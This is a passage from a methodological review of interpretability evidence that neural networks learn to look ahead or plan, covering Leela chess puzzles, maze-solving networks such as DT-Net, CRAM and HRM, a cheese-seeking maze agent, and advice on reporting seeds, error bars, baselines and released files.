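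They attribute the smaller causal effects to the low probability that Leela already gives the correct move, which leaves less room for it to fall. This is plausible, because even absurd moves in their tabulated examples keep a probability of about 0.2 per cent, so a move that starts near 5 per cent can't fall very far. But look-ahead may also be weaker in these puzzles, so their statement that it "operates normally" goes slightly beyond the evidence.

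A middle layer may also rank the right move first for a shallow reason. Earlier layers tend to favour aggressive moves, and 77 per cent of the solutions are checks. The best evidence against this explanation comes from puzzles in which patching indicates look-ahead and the correct move still leads just before the last layer. Cutting the one attention entry removed the move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them. In the rest, other pathways or simple heuristics may have been enough to keep it there. A useful control would be to count how often a middle layer ranks a check that doesn't work first. If this happens about as often as it ranks the right move first, the network may have found the right move in many forgotten puzzles only for a shallow reason.

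### Why Leela drops them

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they steered the activations after layer 13 in a direction that puts less weight on the opponent's threats. They computed the direction from ordinary positions, so it contained no information about the puzzles. With this steering, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions had much less effect.

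This supports the idea that a preference for safety affects the final choice, but it does not show that steering only uncovers solutions Leela had already found. On the general set, steering recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. Leela originally failed about 1,140 puzzles, and steering produced 519 new solutions. Together, these figures imply that about 450 of the failures were forgotten puzzles and 690 had never been solved, so roughly 280 of the new solutions were to forgotten puzzles and almost 240 were not. Puzzles favour aggressive play, so a more aggressive network should solve more of them whether or not it had already found the solutions.

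Leela's errors on the forgotten puzzles come from how the network generalises, not from training targets that favour quiet moves. Leela learns to match the share of visits that a tree search gives to each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 per cent of the visits on average, so matching the search would have meant playing the solution.

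Given these results, evidence of look-ahead in a position does not establish that Leela will play the move the look-ahead supports, and a wrong move is not evidence that look-ahead was absent. The second point is another reason for caution about the composed problems. Jenner and colleagues could not have seen this conflict between look-ahead and the move played, because their filter kept only puzzles that Leela solves. To predict behaviour, a researcher would have to measure how often the two agree across all the positions of interest, including those where the network fails.

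### One network, several analyses

Cruz reanalysed the same trained network, as did Sandmann and colleagues. Leela normally receives the seven preceding positions as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues had fine-tuned it to ignore the earlier positions, so that they wouldn't have to invent a history for every corrupted position, and Cruz used the fine-tuned copy. Sandmann and colleagues removed this possible problem by going back to the original weights and the real game histories. Their probes still reached 90 per cent on solved puzzles, so the fine-tuning did not create that result.

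Both follow-ups built on the code of Jenner and colleagues and used similar methods to corrupt positions, so many possible errors in that design would affect them too. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes and training generations, so the mismatch between middle layers and output is common. However, they ran the causal tests for look-ahead on only one network.

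Other researchers already treat the findings as more general. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a method for fine-tuning a newer Leela network with 191 million parameters, and it applies interpretability results from the older, smaller network to the whole family of networks. That may be right, since the designs are similar, but it remains an assumption until somebody runs the patching and probing tests on the newer network.

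Jenner and colleagues also suggested that a chess network by Ruoss and colleagues, which is similar in design and strength, may have learned to look ahead. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) gives that network a rating of 2750 in standard chess but puts it closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. The rules for moving pieces are almost unchanged, so a general look-ahead algorithm should still work. The drop suggests that much of the network's skill depends on familiar positions. But the network may still calculate tactics well and misjudge the unfamiliar positions that result, so the drop doesn't test look-ahead directly. Tactical puzzles from Chess960 games would separate these possibilities better.

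A researcher could use the public Leela networks to test with little effort how general the original result is, but would need to filter the puzzles, train the probes and look for the important heads afresh for each network. The networks differ in size and training as well as in seed, so it would be hard to tell which of these caused a failure. If the third-move square mattered in most of the networks, and mattered most in 112 puzzles, that would support a general claim about how such networks play these tactics. The researcher would also need to include positions that are rare in the training games, such as composed mates in two, to address the pattern objection.

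## Mazes: how the search claims held up

Most of the mazes in these experiments have no loops, so a solver can fill in dead ends without forming or comparing any routes. Solving these mazes therefore doesn't show that a network learned to search, even though people usually solve mazes by trying routes and backing out of the ones that fail. Dead-end filling turned out to be a nearly correct explanation of how one of the best-studied networks works.

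### Dead-end filling on a small grid

Dead-end filling repeats one rule: delete every open cell that has at most one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal. Here is a maze with nine cells, where S is the start, G is the goal and the lines are open passages:

```
S---b---c
    |
d---e   f
|   |   |
g   h---G
```

Cells c, f and g each have one neighbour, so the first round deletes them. This leaves d with only e as a neighbour, so the second round deletes it. The remaining cells, S, b, e, h and G, form the path.

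The rule works on every maze that is connected and has no loops. In such a maze, exactly one route joins any two cells without backtracking. A dead end other than S or G can't lie on the route between them, so deleting it leaves that route intact. The deletions stop when S and G are the only dead ends left, and the remaining cells form the route.

The rule only uses information about each cell's neighbours and never represents a sequence of moves or its consequences. Yet it produces behaviour that researchers often take as a sign of planning. The number of rounds equals the length of the longest side branch, so a network that follows the rule benefits from extra computation, especially on large mazes. The network could also learn the rule on small mazes and apply it to much larger ones. The jump from 9 × 9 to 801 × 801 mazes mentioned in the first section is therefore impressive generalisation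 but weak evidence of search.

Dead-end filling does not isolate the shortest path in a maze with loops. Suppose the passage between g and h is also open. The first round deletes c and f, which leaves no dead ends. The seven remaining cells allow both the direct step from e to h and the detour through d and g. To mark only the shortest path, a solver needs information about which way is shorter. Mazes with loops can therefore distinguish dead-end filling from a method that chooses between routes.

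### Recurrent and ordinary deep networks

In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether repeating one block of layers works as well as stacking different ones. They generated 60,000 mazes in each of three sizes (9 × 9, 11 × 11 and 13 × 13) and trained networks with effective depths of 8 to 44 layers, counting each repetition. Recurrent and feed-forward networks of equal depth performed almost identically. The table gives accuracy on the smallest mazes for a version of the networks whose filters cover a wider area.

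| Effective depth | Recurrent | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| 12 | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| 16 | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 95.0% |

If high accuracy were evidence that the recurrent network had learned to search, it would be equally good evidence for the feed-forward one.

Adding layers also kept improving accuracy after the networks were deep enough for information to cross the whole maze. In the networks with ordinary filters, that takes eight convolutions for the smallest mazes and 12 for the largest, but accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that solving mazes takes more computation than is needed to bring distant pixels into range.

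Dead-end filling could also explain why depth helps. A 9 × 9 maze has 25 cells and 24 open passages, or 49 open pixels, so a winding side branch can be much longer than eight pixels. A network that removes one pixel per layer from the end of each branch would need many layers to clear a long one, and a network that extends possible routes one pixel at a time would also need many. The benefit of depth therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

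### Published solvers on unfamiliar mazes

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Brandon Knutson and colleagues tested two published networks on mazes unlike those the networks were trained on. DT-Net, from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, is recurrent. PI-Net is an implicit network, which solves for a state that its layers leave unchanged and reads the answer from that state. Each has 0.78 million parameters and was trained on the same 50,000 mazes, which were all 9 × 9, had no loops and started in a dead end.

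Knutson and colleagues used the original weights, so their tests are a reanalysis. They tested each network on 100 mazes of each size, then compared DT-Net and PI-Net to the dead-end filling algorithm on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, some with loops and some without.

| Test | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9, start in a dead end | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 9 × 9, start anywhere | 72% correct | 94% correct |
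| Larger mazes, start in a dead end | 100% correct up to 99 × 99 | Nearly 100% correct up to 59 × 59, then lower |
| Mazes with loops | Accuracy falls steeply | Accuracy falls steeply |
| Same output as dead-end filling | 98.8% of mazes | Low agreement |

The 98.8 per cent agreement between DT-Net and dead-end filling is good evidence about how DT-Net works because it includes shared mistakes. Any correct solver agrees with dead-end filling on mazes without loops, but on mazes with loops DT-Net also wrongly leaves the loops in its answer, as dead-end filling does. The figure is an average over both kinds of maze, so agreement could be lower on the more informative mazes with loops. If half of the mazes had loops and all the disagreements fell in that half, agreement there would still be 97.6 per cent.

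This result also shows why high accuracy in training reveals little about which rule a network has learned. In the training mazes, "mark the shortest path" and "keep whatever is not in a dead end" always give the same answer, so nothing in the training data favored the first rule over the second. Knutson and colleagues suggest that networks like DT-Net may learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data.

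DT-Net's behaviour does not fully match dead-end filling, which works wherever the start is. When the start could be anywhere, DT-Net failed on 28 per cent of 9 × 9 mazes. Some starts were still dead ends by chance. If a fifth were, and DT-Net solved all of those mazes, its accuracy on the rest was only 65 per cent. Accuracy was lower when the start had more open neighbours, and many of the mistakes were at or next to the start.

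DT-Net may have learned to rely on the start having a single exit, as it always did in training. This can't explain every error, since Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the errors and some answers lacked large parts of the path. Still, the failures don't support the claim that DT-Net learned to search, because a general search procedure should also handle several exits.

PI-Net is harder to classify. Its answers usually resembled those of dead-end filling, but they were missing short segments in large mazes and mazes with many loops. The comparison counts an answer as different if even one pixel differs, so PI-Net could still be using an imperfect version of dead-end filling despite low agreement. A researcher could measure the share of matching pixels among those where dead-end filling and the shortest path differ.

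PI-Net's results also depend on how many earlier states can be stored by the program that looks for the unchanging state. With a limit of 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49 × 49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000 to get the results in the table. A group that used the old value could have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't generalise to larger mazes.

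A network can give the right answer even if its internal state hasn't settled. After 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net usually alternated between two internal states, yet it solved every loop-free maze whose start was a dead end. PI-Net always settled but made mistakes on the largest mazes. Convergence of the activations therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer, although researchers have explained the success of recurrent solvers by their convergence on a solution.

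### Retraining on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes that included loops. They trained DT-Net again but couldn't adapt the training code for PI-Net, so they replaced it with a simpler implicit network called IT-Net. For comparison, they added FF-Net, a feed-forward network with 30 layers and 8.9 million parameters.

The paper doesn't report how many seeds were used. Each combination of network and training set took about 10 GPU-hours, and the total was about 180, which implies 18 combinations. Apparently one network was trained for each, after the settings that worked best were chosen, so the results don't show how much networks vary between seeds.

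Adding loops to the training mazes raised overall accuracy sharply, especially for DT-Net, when each remaining wall had only a 1 per cent chance of being opened. A loop-free 9 × 9 maze has 16 walls that could be opened, so the chance that at least one opens is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent. About 13,000 of the 90,000 training mazes therefore contained loops.

The retrained networks did better overall but generalised less well to larger mazes than before. Knutson and colleagues could not identify an algorithm in the networks' behaviour. The jump in performance may mean that DT-Net switched to a method that can handle loops, but the results would also fit a collection of rules that works mainly on small mazes.

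IT-Net is the more interesting candidate for a method that chooses between routes. Even when trained only on mazes without loops, it handled loops better than the other networks. In one example it marked a shortest path different from the one in the answer key, and in another it marked a valid route that was longer than necessary. In both cases it did more than delete dead ends, but two examples are not enough to show how it chose.

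A better test would use pairs of mazes that each contain one loop. In the first maze, the left side of the loop is shorter. In the second, the left side is lengthened far from the junction, making the right side shorter. A network that compares lengths should switch sides, while one that picks a side based on a familiar shape or direction near the junction often should not. Mirrored copies would control for a general bias toward left or right.

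### An energy model with 18 weights

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) provides the simplest learned baseline for maze solving. Its model, CRAM, assigns an energy to every possible answer and changes an answer one cell at a time to lower its energy. For mazes it has 18 learned weights, which determine how much turning on a cell changes the energy, given the state of the cells around it. The same weights apply everywhere in the maze.

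A simplified energy shows how this leads to dead-end filling. Suppose each cell that is on adds 1.5 to the energy and each connection between two on cells subtracts 1. In the nine-cell maze above, without the extra passage, turning everything on gives 9 × 1.5 − 8, or 5.5. Turning off a dead end removes 1.5 but loses one connection, so the energy falls by 0.5. Turning off a cell in the middle of a path loses two connections, so the energy rises by 0.5. The model therefore turns off c, f, g and d and stops at the path, which has an energy of 3.5.

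In this example, the path isn't the lowest-energy answer, because the energy is only 3 when just S and G are on. In the mazes Hoover and colleagues used for development, the empty board also always had a lower energy than the solution. CRAM finds the path only because it begins with every open cell on. The designers chose that starting point, so part of the algorithm came from them and the rest came from the training examples.

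Hoover and colleagues tested CRAM on Maze-Unique, a set of 30 × 30 mazes with only one path from start to goal. They also trained seven recurrent (in their term, "looped") networks. Except for one published score, the figures are means and standard deviations over three training seeds.

| Model | Parameters | Maze-Unique solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27.0 million | 40.0 ± 33.9% |
| TRM | 6.8 million | 92.2 ± 13.4% |
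| EBR | 1.8 million | 89.8 ± 6.4% |
| EqR | 0.26 million | 93.0% (published) |
| FRM | 8.0 million | 97.3 ± 2.8% |
| GRAM | 10.9 million | 98.6 ± 1.3% |
| TRMP | 0.06 million | 99.2 ± 0.3% |
| CRAM | 18 | 100.0 ± 0.0% |

CRAM trained in 0.13 seconds, while the looped networks took 2 to 23 hours. A version with hand-set weights, limited to three distinct values, also solved every test maze. A perfect score on Maze-Unique is not evidence of search, because a model that never represents a route can achieve it.

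The comparison is weaker evidence that the looped networks are poor maze solvers, because HRM, TRM, GRAM and EBR had no published training recipe for Maze-Unique. Hoover and colleagues used the recipes for another set of mazes unchanged. CRAM's design also gave it an advantage by restricting it to the same local rules everywhere.

The averages also hide large differences between training runs. No run can score above 100 per cent, so TRM's mean and standard deviation are possible only if two runs solved nearly every maze and the third solved about 77 per cent. Three runs of a smaller EqR configuration, each with a different seed, solved 100, 99.6 and 0 per cent of the mazes.

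CRAM also doesn't show that the looped networks use dead-end filling. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the networks' mistakes with those of dead-end filling on mazes with loops, as Knutson and colleagues did for DT-Net.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its successors

Guan Wang and colleagues released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has two connected recurrent modules, a slow one meant to plan and a fast one meant to work out details. An outer loop feeds the result back into the model to refine it further. The modules' names describe what the designers intended, so they are not evidence that the slow module plans.

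The main maze test for HRM is Maze-Hard, a set of 30 × 30 mazes with loops. Wang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 74.5 per cent. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller network with a similar approach, has a published accuracy of 85.3 per cent. Dead-end filling can't explain these results, since CRAM in its original form solved none of the Maze-Hard test mazes.

The scores are also hard to interpret because a network's answer counts as correct only if it matches one particular shortest path, while every maze that Hoover and colleagues checked during development had at least 512. The labelling program settles ties by trying directions in a fixed order (down, left, right, up). A network that picked one of 512 shortest paths at random would match the label 0.2 per cent of the time, even though every answer would be a shortest path. HRM and TRM must therefore have learned much of the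 program's tie-breaking rule, and some of their answers marked wrong may be valid shortest paths. Accepting any shortest path would give a clearer measure of how well they solve mazes.

Hoover and colleagues also extended CRAM to handle loops by adding a hidden layer in which a signal spreads from the goal and weakens with each step. On every update, a cell adds up its neighbours' values and divides by a learned number m, and the goal receives an extra input of 1. With m = 10 and the extra passage open in the small maze above, h ends up at about 0.01 and d at about 0.0002. At e, choosing the neighbour with the larger value therefore leads to h, which is the shorter way.

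With 11 more weights, this version solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes in each of three training runs. It is a useful positive control for testing whether a network represents distance to the goal, though its designers built in the method for computing that distance. The method resembles value iteration more than a comparison of complete routes, so even an excellent Maze-Hard score doesn't show that a network searches in the sense used here.

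*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), by Zirui Ren and Ziming Liu, tracks HRM's internal states on Maze-Hard. When HRM succeeds, it nearly always finds the solution in the first few rounds of refinement. Less often, it drifts towards a stable wrong answer. Ren and Liu suggest that mazes may be easier for neural networks than Sudoku.

An early solution doesn't show whether HRM searched for it, because each round involves many layers of computation and could include several search steps. But early solutions do mean that the later rounds contribute little on most of the mazes HRM solves. Ren and Liu also improved accuracy by adding a version of each maze with the start and goal swapped. This suggests that HRM sometimes solves a maze in one direction but not the other, although the shortest distance is the same both ways.

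Most of the other evidence about HRM comes from puzzles other than mazes. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, where a solver must infer from examples how to transform a coloured grid. HRM solved 32 per cent of the hidden tasks. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged, accuracy on the public tasks came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's. Even this small gap may not come from the two-module design, because the transformer was not tuned and used less computation.

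The outer loop mattered more. One round of refinement raised accuracy by 13 points, but most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes and tested with one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. A researcher who tested only the fully trained model might attribute its skill to the extra passes at test time, when much of it came from training.

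*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found a similar pattern in TRM, which reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step. Voting over 1,000 samples added 10.75 percentage points to its accuracy. Replacing the puzzle's identifier with a blank or random label reduced accuracy to zero, so the model depends on having seen that identifier in training.

These are good reasons to be cautious about claims of planning on ARC-AGI, but they don't directly apply to mazes, because Maze-Hard has one fixed task whereas ARC-AGI has a different rule for each puzzle. The most useful missing experiment would train HRM and an ordinary transformer of the same size on Maze-Hard, with the same outer loop and several seeds, and count any shortest path as correct.

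Results that favour recurrence need the same caution. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five architectures on a grid puzzle. Over 16 steps, HRM and other recurrent models steadily corrected their mistakes, while a plain transformer didn't improve. The study's maze analysis uses published HRM weights without retraining, so it only reanalyses one trained network.

### A maze agent with a goal

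A network can also represent where it is going without planning how to get there. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent with reinforcement learning in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. The paper claims that the network represents goals, which is different from claiming that it plans.

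Mini and colleagues first tried to predict which goal the agent would pursue. In mazes where it had to choose, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A model based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, making a little over a third fewer errors than that baseline.

Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for walking distance. If the agent compared the lengths of possible routes, its choice should depend mainly on walking distance. The result therefore suggests that the agent responds partly to straight-line distance, although it could still work out a route after choosing where to go.

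The main intervention has a well-chosen control. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one point in the network seemed to track the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's preferred action at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 per cent. Both replacements put realistic activations into the same channels, so the difference is good evidence that the location of the cheese matters. The changes that occurred when the cheese was in the same place show that the channels also carry some other information.

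Changing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent towards a chosen location, but this worked less well for locations far from the agent's usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese had a stronger effect than changing all 11 channels, so the network probably also tracks the cheese outside those channels.

None of these experiments tests how the agent finds its way. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any location. Changing the represented goal can change the agent's direction whether it works out that route in advance or follows local cues.

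The evidence that the findings hold across random seeds is also limited. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, but each had a different area for the cheese. The findings about the agent's choices were mostly consistent across more than a dozen of these networks, but the detailed work on channels concentrated on one.

A test like the one suggested for the ResNet in Sokoban would help here. The researcher could keep the cheese and the agent in place but close one passage near the cheese and open another, so that the correct branch at the agent's first junction changes. If the agent chooses correctly in many such pairs of mazes, it must use information about the whole route. The researcher could then look for that information in the activations and compare it with what dead-end filling would produce.

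## What to report so that others can check the claim

Some doubts about the Sokoban, chess and maze studies remain only because a paper omitted a number that its researchers probably had. Bush and colleagues reported only the average result for five random vectors, and the paper on maze extrapolation doesn't give the number of seeds for its retrained networks. Readers can rarely recover such details later, although researchers can easily record them during a study.

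### The claim and its scope

A paper that claims a network learned to plan should state what the network does, in which positions it does so, and which networks the claim covers. The main chess result could read: "This Leela network uses information about its own next move to choose the present one, in Lichess puzzles that it solves and Little Demon 2 does not." Little Demon 2 is the weaker network that Jenner and colleagues used to filter the puzzles.

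One network can support a claim that learned look-ahead is possible. A claim about a training recipe needs several seeds, and a claim about neural networks in general needs several architectures and tasks. Bush and colleagues write in their abstract that model-free agents "can learn to plan", which is only a claim of possibility. Readers who drop the word "can" make the claim much stronger.

Claims also change as people announce and discuss them. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* concludes, with low confidence, that the FAR.AI network does not search by comparing plans. But *Pacing outside the box*, a post announcing the network's release, calls it a mesa-optimiser, which by Hubinger and colleagues' definition must perform search. In chess, the critic's post is titled *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, although Jenner and colleagues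 had claimed only look-ahead. A sentence listing what the study does not claim would help prevent such confusion.

Papers also need to define their units, such as what the chess papers count as a move. A 9 × 9 maze in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* is 5 × 5 in the software that generates it, because the larger figure also counts the walls and passages between cells.

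### Networks, error bars and filters

Researchers should report how many networks they trained, how many they discarded and why they discarded each one. Otherwise readers can't tell a reliable effect from the best result of many attempts. The FAR.AI team did this unusually well. Its training code, AlignmentResearch's *Train Learned Planners*, includes every experiment the team ran to find errors and tune settings. The scripts for the final runs start at number 61, so readers can see that a lot of work came before them. *Trained learned planners* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) identifies the best network of each architecture and gives the settings for every released run.

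Every error bar needs a statement of what varied and how the researchers calculated it. The symbol ± has three meanings in the main studies:

- Bush and colleagues give one standard deviation over five probes.
- Jenner and colleagues mostly give two standard errors.
- *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* gives a 95 per cent limit from resampling the data points.

With five values, two standard errors equal 0.89 standard deviations (2/√5), so a range of plus or minus two standard errors is nearly as wide as one of plus or minus one standard deviation. With 50 values, two standard errors equal only 0.28 standard deviations, so reporting them would make the same results look more than three times as precise as reporting the standard deviation.

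None of these error bars covers variation between trained networks. For the chess baseline, Jenner and colleagues report 15 ± 2 per cent for probes on an untrained Leela, but their code repository, leela-interp, lists a single untrained network, so the range covers the training of the probes and the sample of puzzles but not the choice of random weights. They warn that unknown systematic errors might be much larger than the statistical ones.

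A study that filters its positions should report how many remain after each step and how the filter changes their makeup. Jenner and colleagues give the totals before and after filtering, and the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square. They explain that the total fell mainly because the weaker network could solve many of the original puzzles, but they don't give counts for each of their three conditions. When Sandmann and colleagues applied the same criteria, they got 23,601 puzzles instead of about 22,500. They used Leela's original weights rather than the fine-tuned copy, which may explain the difference, but a list of puzzle identifiers would let others check.

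Sandmann and colleagues also show how much a filter can change the sample. Among the puzzles that Leela solved in a middle layer and then got wrong, 57 per cent involved a sacrifice in a general set, compared with 87 per cent in the filtered set.

Leaving out steps within an episode also counts as filtering. The FAR.AI team tested its probes on data that left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. That is reasonable for testing whether a finished plan exists, but the scores don't apply to the agent's first decisions.

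### Baselines, examples and tests that found nothing

Researchers should plot every baseline's score alongside the main result, using the same measure and the same positions. If they pick the best of 15 layers for the trained network, they should also pick the best of 15 for the baseline. The plot should show each network as its own dot.

Readers also need to know how the researchers chose their examples. Jenner and colleagues chose heads and puzzles at random to illustrate the attention heads that follow a piece's legal moves, so the pictures give a fair impression of the heads they had identified. Selected examples are useful for explaining a mechanism, but a study should show a random sample next to them. Twenty random levels would be enough to reveal many problems. A behaviour that occurs in 10 per cent of levels has a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of appearing in none of the 20, while one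 that occurs in half of levels will almost certainly appear.

Reporting tests that found nothing helps readers judge how many explanations the researchers tried. Jenner and colleagues report that the square of the opponent's reply was not unusually important, and that they don't know why. The reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or hiding it may not make the first move look worse. The FAR.AI team described its failed attempts to find search, so readers can see why the later account of search in the same network doesn't directly contradict those results. A null result is most useful when the researchers also report the smallest effect their test could have detected and the test's result on a positive control.

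### Files to release

The leela-interp repository is a good example. It provides the trained network, the untrained copy, the weaker network, and the puzzles before and after filtering, with a command for each main result. A critic can use the unfiltered puzzles and the weaker network to try another filter. Readers can also check the script that builds the puzzle set to see which of the published thresholds the researchers used.

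According to the instructions, the probe experiment needs about 70 GB of memory. This fits the size of the data, which is 66 GB (22,500 puzzles × 64 squares × 768 activations × 15 layers × 4 bytes). Checking only layer 12 requires storing 4.4 GB, so a command for single layers would let many more people repeat the result.

FAR AI's *learned-planner* repository contains trained networks for the DRC and the ResNet, along with probes. It includes five run folders for DRC(3,3), which matches the number of networks the team trained. These files let others test a claim on several networks without running ten billion steps of training.

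Checkpoints from throughout training take up little space. The FAR.AI DRC has about 1.29 million parameters, or 5.1 MB at four bytes each, so 50 checkpoints would need about 260 MB. With checkpoints from several runs, another group could test whether plan representations and the benefit of thinking steps emerge together.

Released weights do not replace usable training code, as Knutson and colleagues found when they tried to retrain the maze solver PI-Net. Links can also be missing, as in one version of the FAR.AI paper, which announces an open release but leaves out the addresses because of anonymous review. A licence is useful too. The FAR.AI files have one, but Jenner and colleagues could find none for the Leela weights.

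### One result, reported twice

Suppose a group trains recurrent agents on a box-pushing puzzle. A typical results paragraph for this invented study might read:

> Linear probes decode the agent's future box pushes with a macro F1 of 0.91 ± 0.01, compared with 0.27 from the raw board. Adding the probe's vectors to the activations makes the agent take a longer route in 78 ± 2 per cent of levels, compared with 22 ± 17 per cent for random vectors. We conclude that recurrent agents learn to plan.

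A fuller report of the same study would be:

> We trained 12 agents from different seeds and excluded two that solved fewer than 90 per cent of ordinary levels, a limit we set before training. We developed our tests on agent 1 and ran them unchanged on the other nine. In those nine, probes for future box pushes had a mean macro F1 of 0.88 (standard deviation between agents 0.03). Probes of the same size reached 0.44 on 20 untrained copies and 0.71 on memoryless agents that solved about as many levels. Of 60 level designs, we dropped 10 in which some agent took the long route without intervention. In the other 50, the probe's vectors made agents take the long route in 64 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval 53 to 75, from variation between agents). Random vectors of equal length did so in 22 per cent, and the probe's vectors did so in 12 per cent when applied to squares outside both routes.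 The probe's vectors were more effective than all 99 random draws in seven agents, but not in agents 4 and 9. When we lengthened the shorter route, at a point far from the start, until the other route was shorter, agents switched in only 8 per cent of 400 cases. We conclude that this recipe often produces agents that represent and use future box pushes, but we do not claim that they compare routes.

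| Doubt about the first version | What the second version adds |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 may be unusual | Results from nine other agents, including two failures |
| The ± may cover only repeated probe training | An interval based on variation between agents |
| Any competent agent might score well | A score of 0.71 for memoryless agents |
| Some random vectors may work just as well | A comparison with 99 random draws in each agent |
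| Changing any squares might have the same effect | A test on squares outside both routes |
| The researchers may have adjusted the tests until they worked | Tests fixed on one agent before use on the others |
| "Plan" may suggest that the agent compares routes | A test of that ability, which mostly failed |

The second version makes a weaker claim, but readers have more reason to believe it. It also shows that agent 1 was easier to steer than most, and that much of what the probes read is also present in agents without memory. Seven successes in nine agents are compatible with a recipe that works only 45 per cent of the time, so the conclusion uses "often" rather than "usually". Some doubts remain, such as a possible error in code that all the tests share.

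### What the main studies reported

The table compares what four of the main studies reported on these points, not how strong their evidence is.

| Item | Bush and colleagues | *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* | Jenner and colleagues | *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A model-free agent can learn to plan | This DRC has a plan that affects its moves | Leela looks ahead in some positions | One solver approximates dead-end filling |
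| Networks | One main agent, some variants | Five per architecture, best one analysed | One existing network, fine-tuned | Two existing networks, then new ones |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation over five probes | Resampled data points | Mostly two standard errors | Sample sizes for the plots |
| Positions | 25 hand-made designs per intervention type | Hard levels, without first five steps for probes | 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles | Mazes generated by stated rules |
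| Baselines | Raw board, random vectors | Probes for other quantities, ResNet | Untrained network, other squares | Dead-end filling, feed-forward network |
| Examples | Selected, with more in appendices | Selected, with videos | One main puzzle, some random ones | Selected successes and failures |
| Null results | No clear list of future actions | No value probe, no link to search effort | Reply square not unusually important | No clear algorithm after retraining |
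| Release | No link in the main text | Networks, probes, code | Networks, untrained copy, puzzles, code | Public maze generator |

The most common gap is in how many networks the detailed analysis covers. Jenner and colleagues and the FAR.AI team released most of what a critic needs to reanalyse their networks, but neither paper shows whether its main mechanism also appears in networks trained from other seeds.

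### Registering predictions in advance

Before running a test, researchers can register a prediction by publishing a dated description of the test and of the results that would count against their claim. Registration prevents them from changing the test or the claim to fit the results. It only partly suits interpretability research, because researchers often don't know what to test until they have explored a network.

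Vasil Georgiev, an author of the chess study, noticed the important attention head in layer 12 during exploratory experiments and guessed that it carried information from the third-move square back to the first. The team could not have registered that prediction at the start, but once he had made it, they could have registered the expected effect and the controls before testing it on puzzles not used for exploration.

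Testing on separate puzzles would have made little difference in this case. The head stood out among 360, and if all 360 effects were random, the largest would average about three standard errors. With thousands of puzzles, a standard error might be 0.02, so chance would explain an effect of only about 0.06. It is less certain whether another network has a similar head, so researchers would learn more by exploring one network and registering predictions about others.

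A good prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong, so "the agents will show signs of planning" is too vague to register. For the DRC, researchers could predict that vectors from newly trained probes will beat all 99 random draws in at least seven of nine new agents, and state that a result of four or fewer will count against the claim.

Registration is easy to abuse when the weights are public. The chess experiments take about a day, so a researcher could run them first and then register only the successful ones. Registering the tests before training new networks makes this harder. The researcher could also commit to deriving the training seeds from a public random number that has not been generated yet.

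### Checklists and replication venues

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has required a checklist with submitted papers since 2021. Authors must say whether the claims match the results, what the error bars cover, whether code and data are available, and how much computation the work needed, including failed experiments. They may answer "no" if they give a reason. The chess paper appeared at NeurIPS and covers most of these items well, but all of its main results come from one trained network. It's hard to catch this with a general checklist, because whether one network is enough depends on the claim.

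Some evidence suggests that such rules change what researchers release. NeurIPS introduced an earlier checklist and a policy encouraging code submission in 2019, and the organisers reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three-quarters within a year. The comparison doesn't isolate the checklist's effect, because the policy arrived at the same time and sharing code was already becoming more common. More shared code also doesn't mean that more people rerun it, or that the conclusions are more often right.

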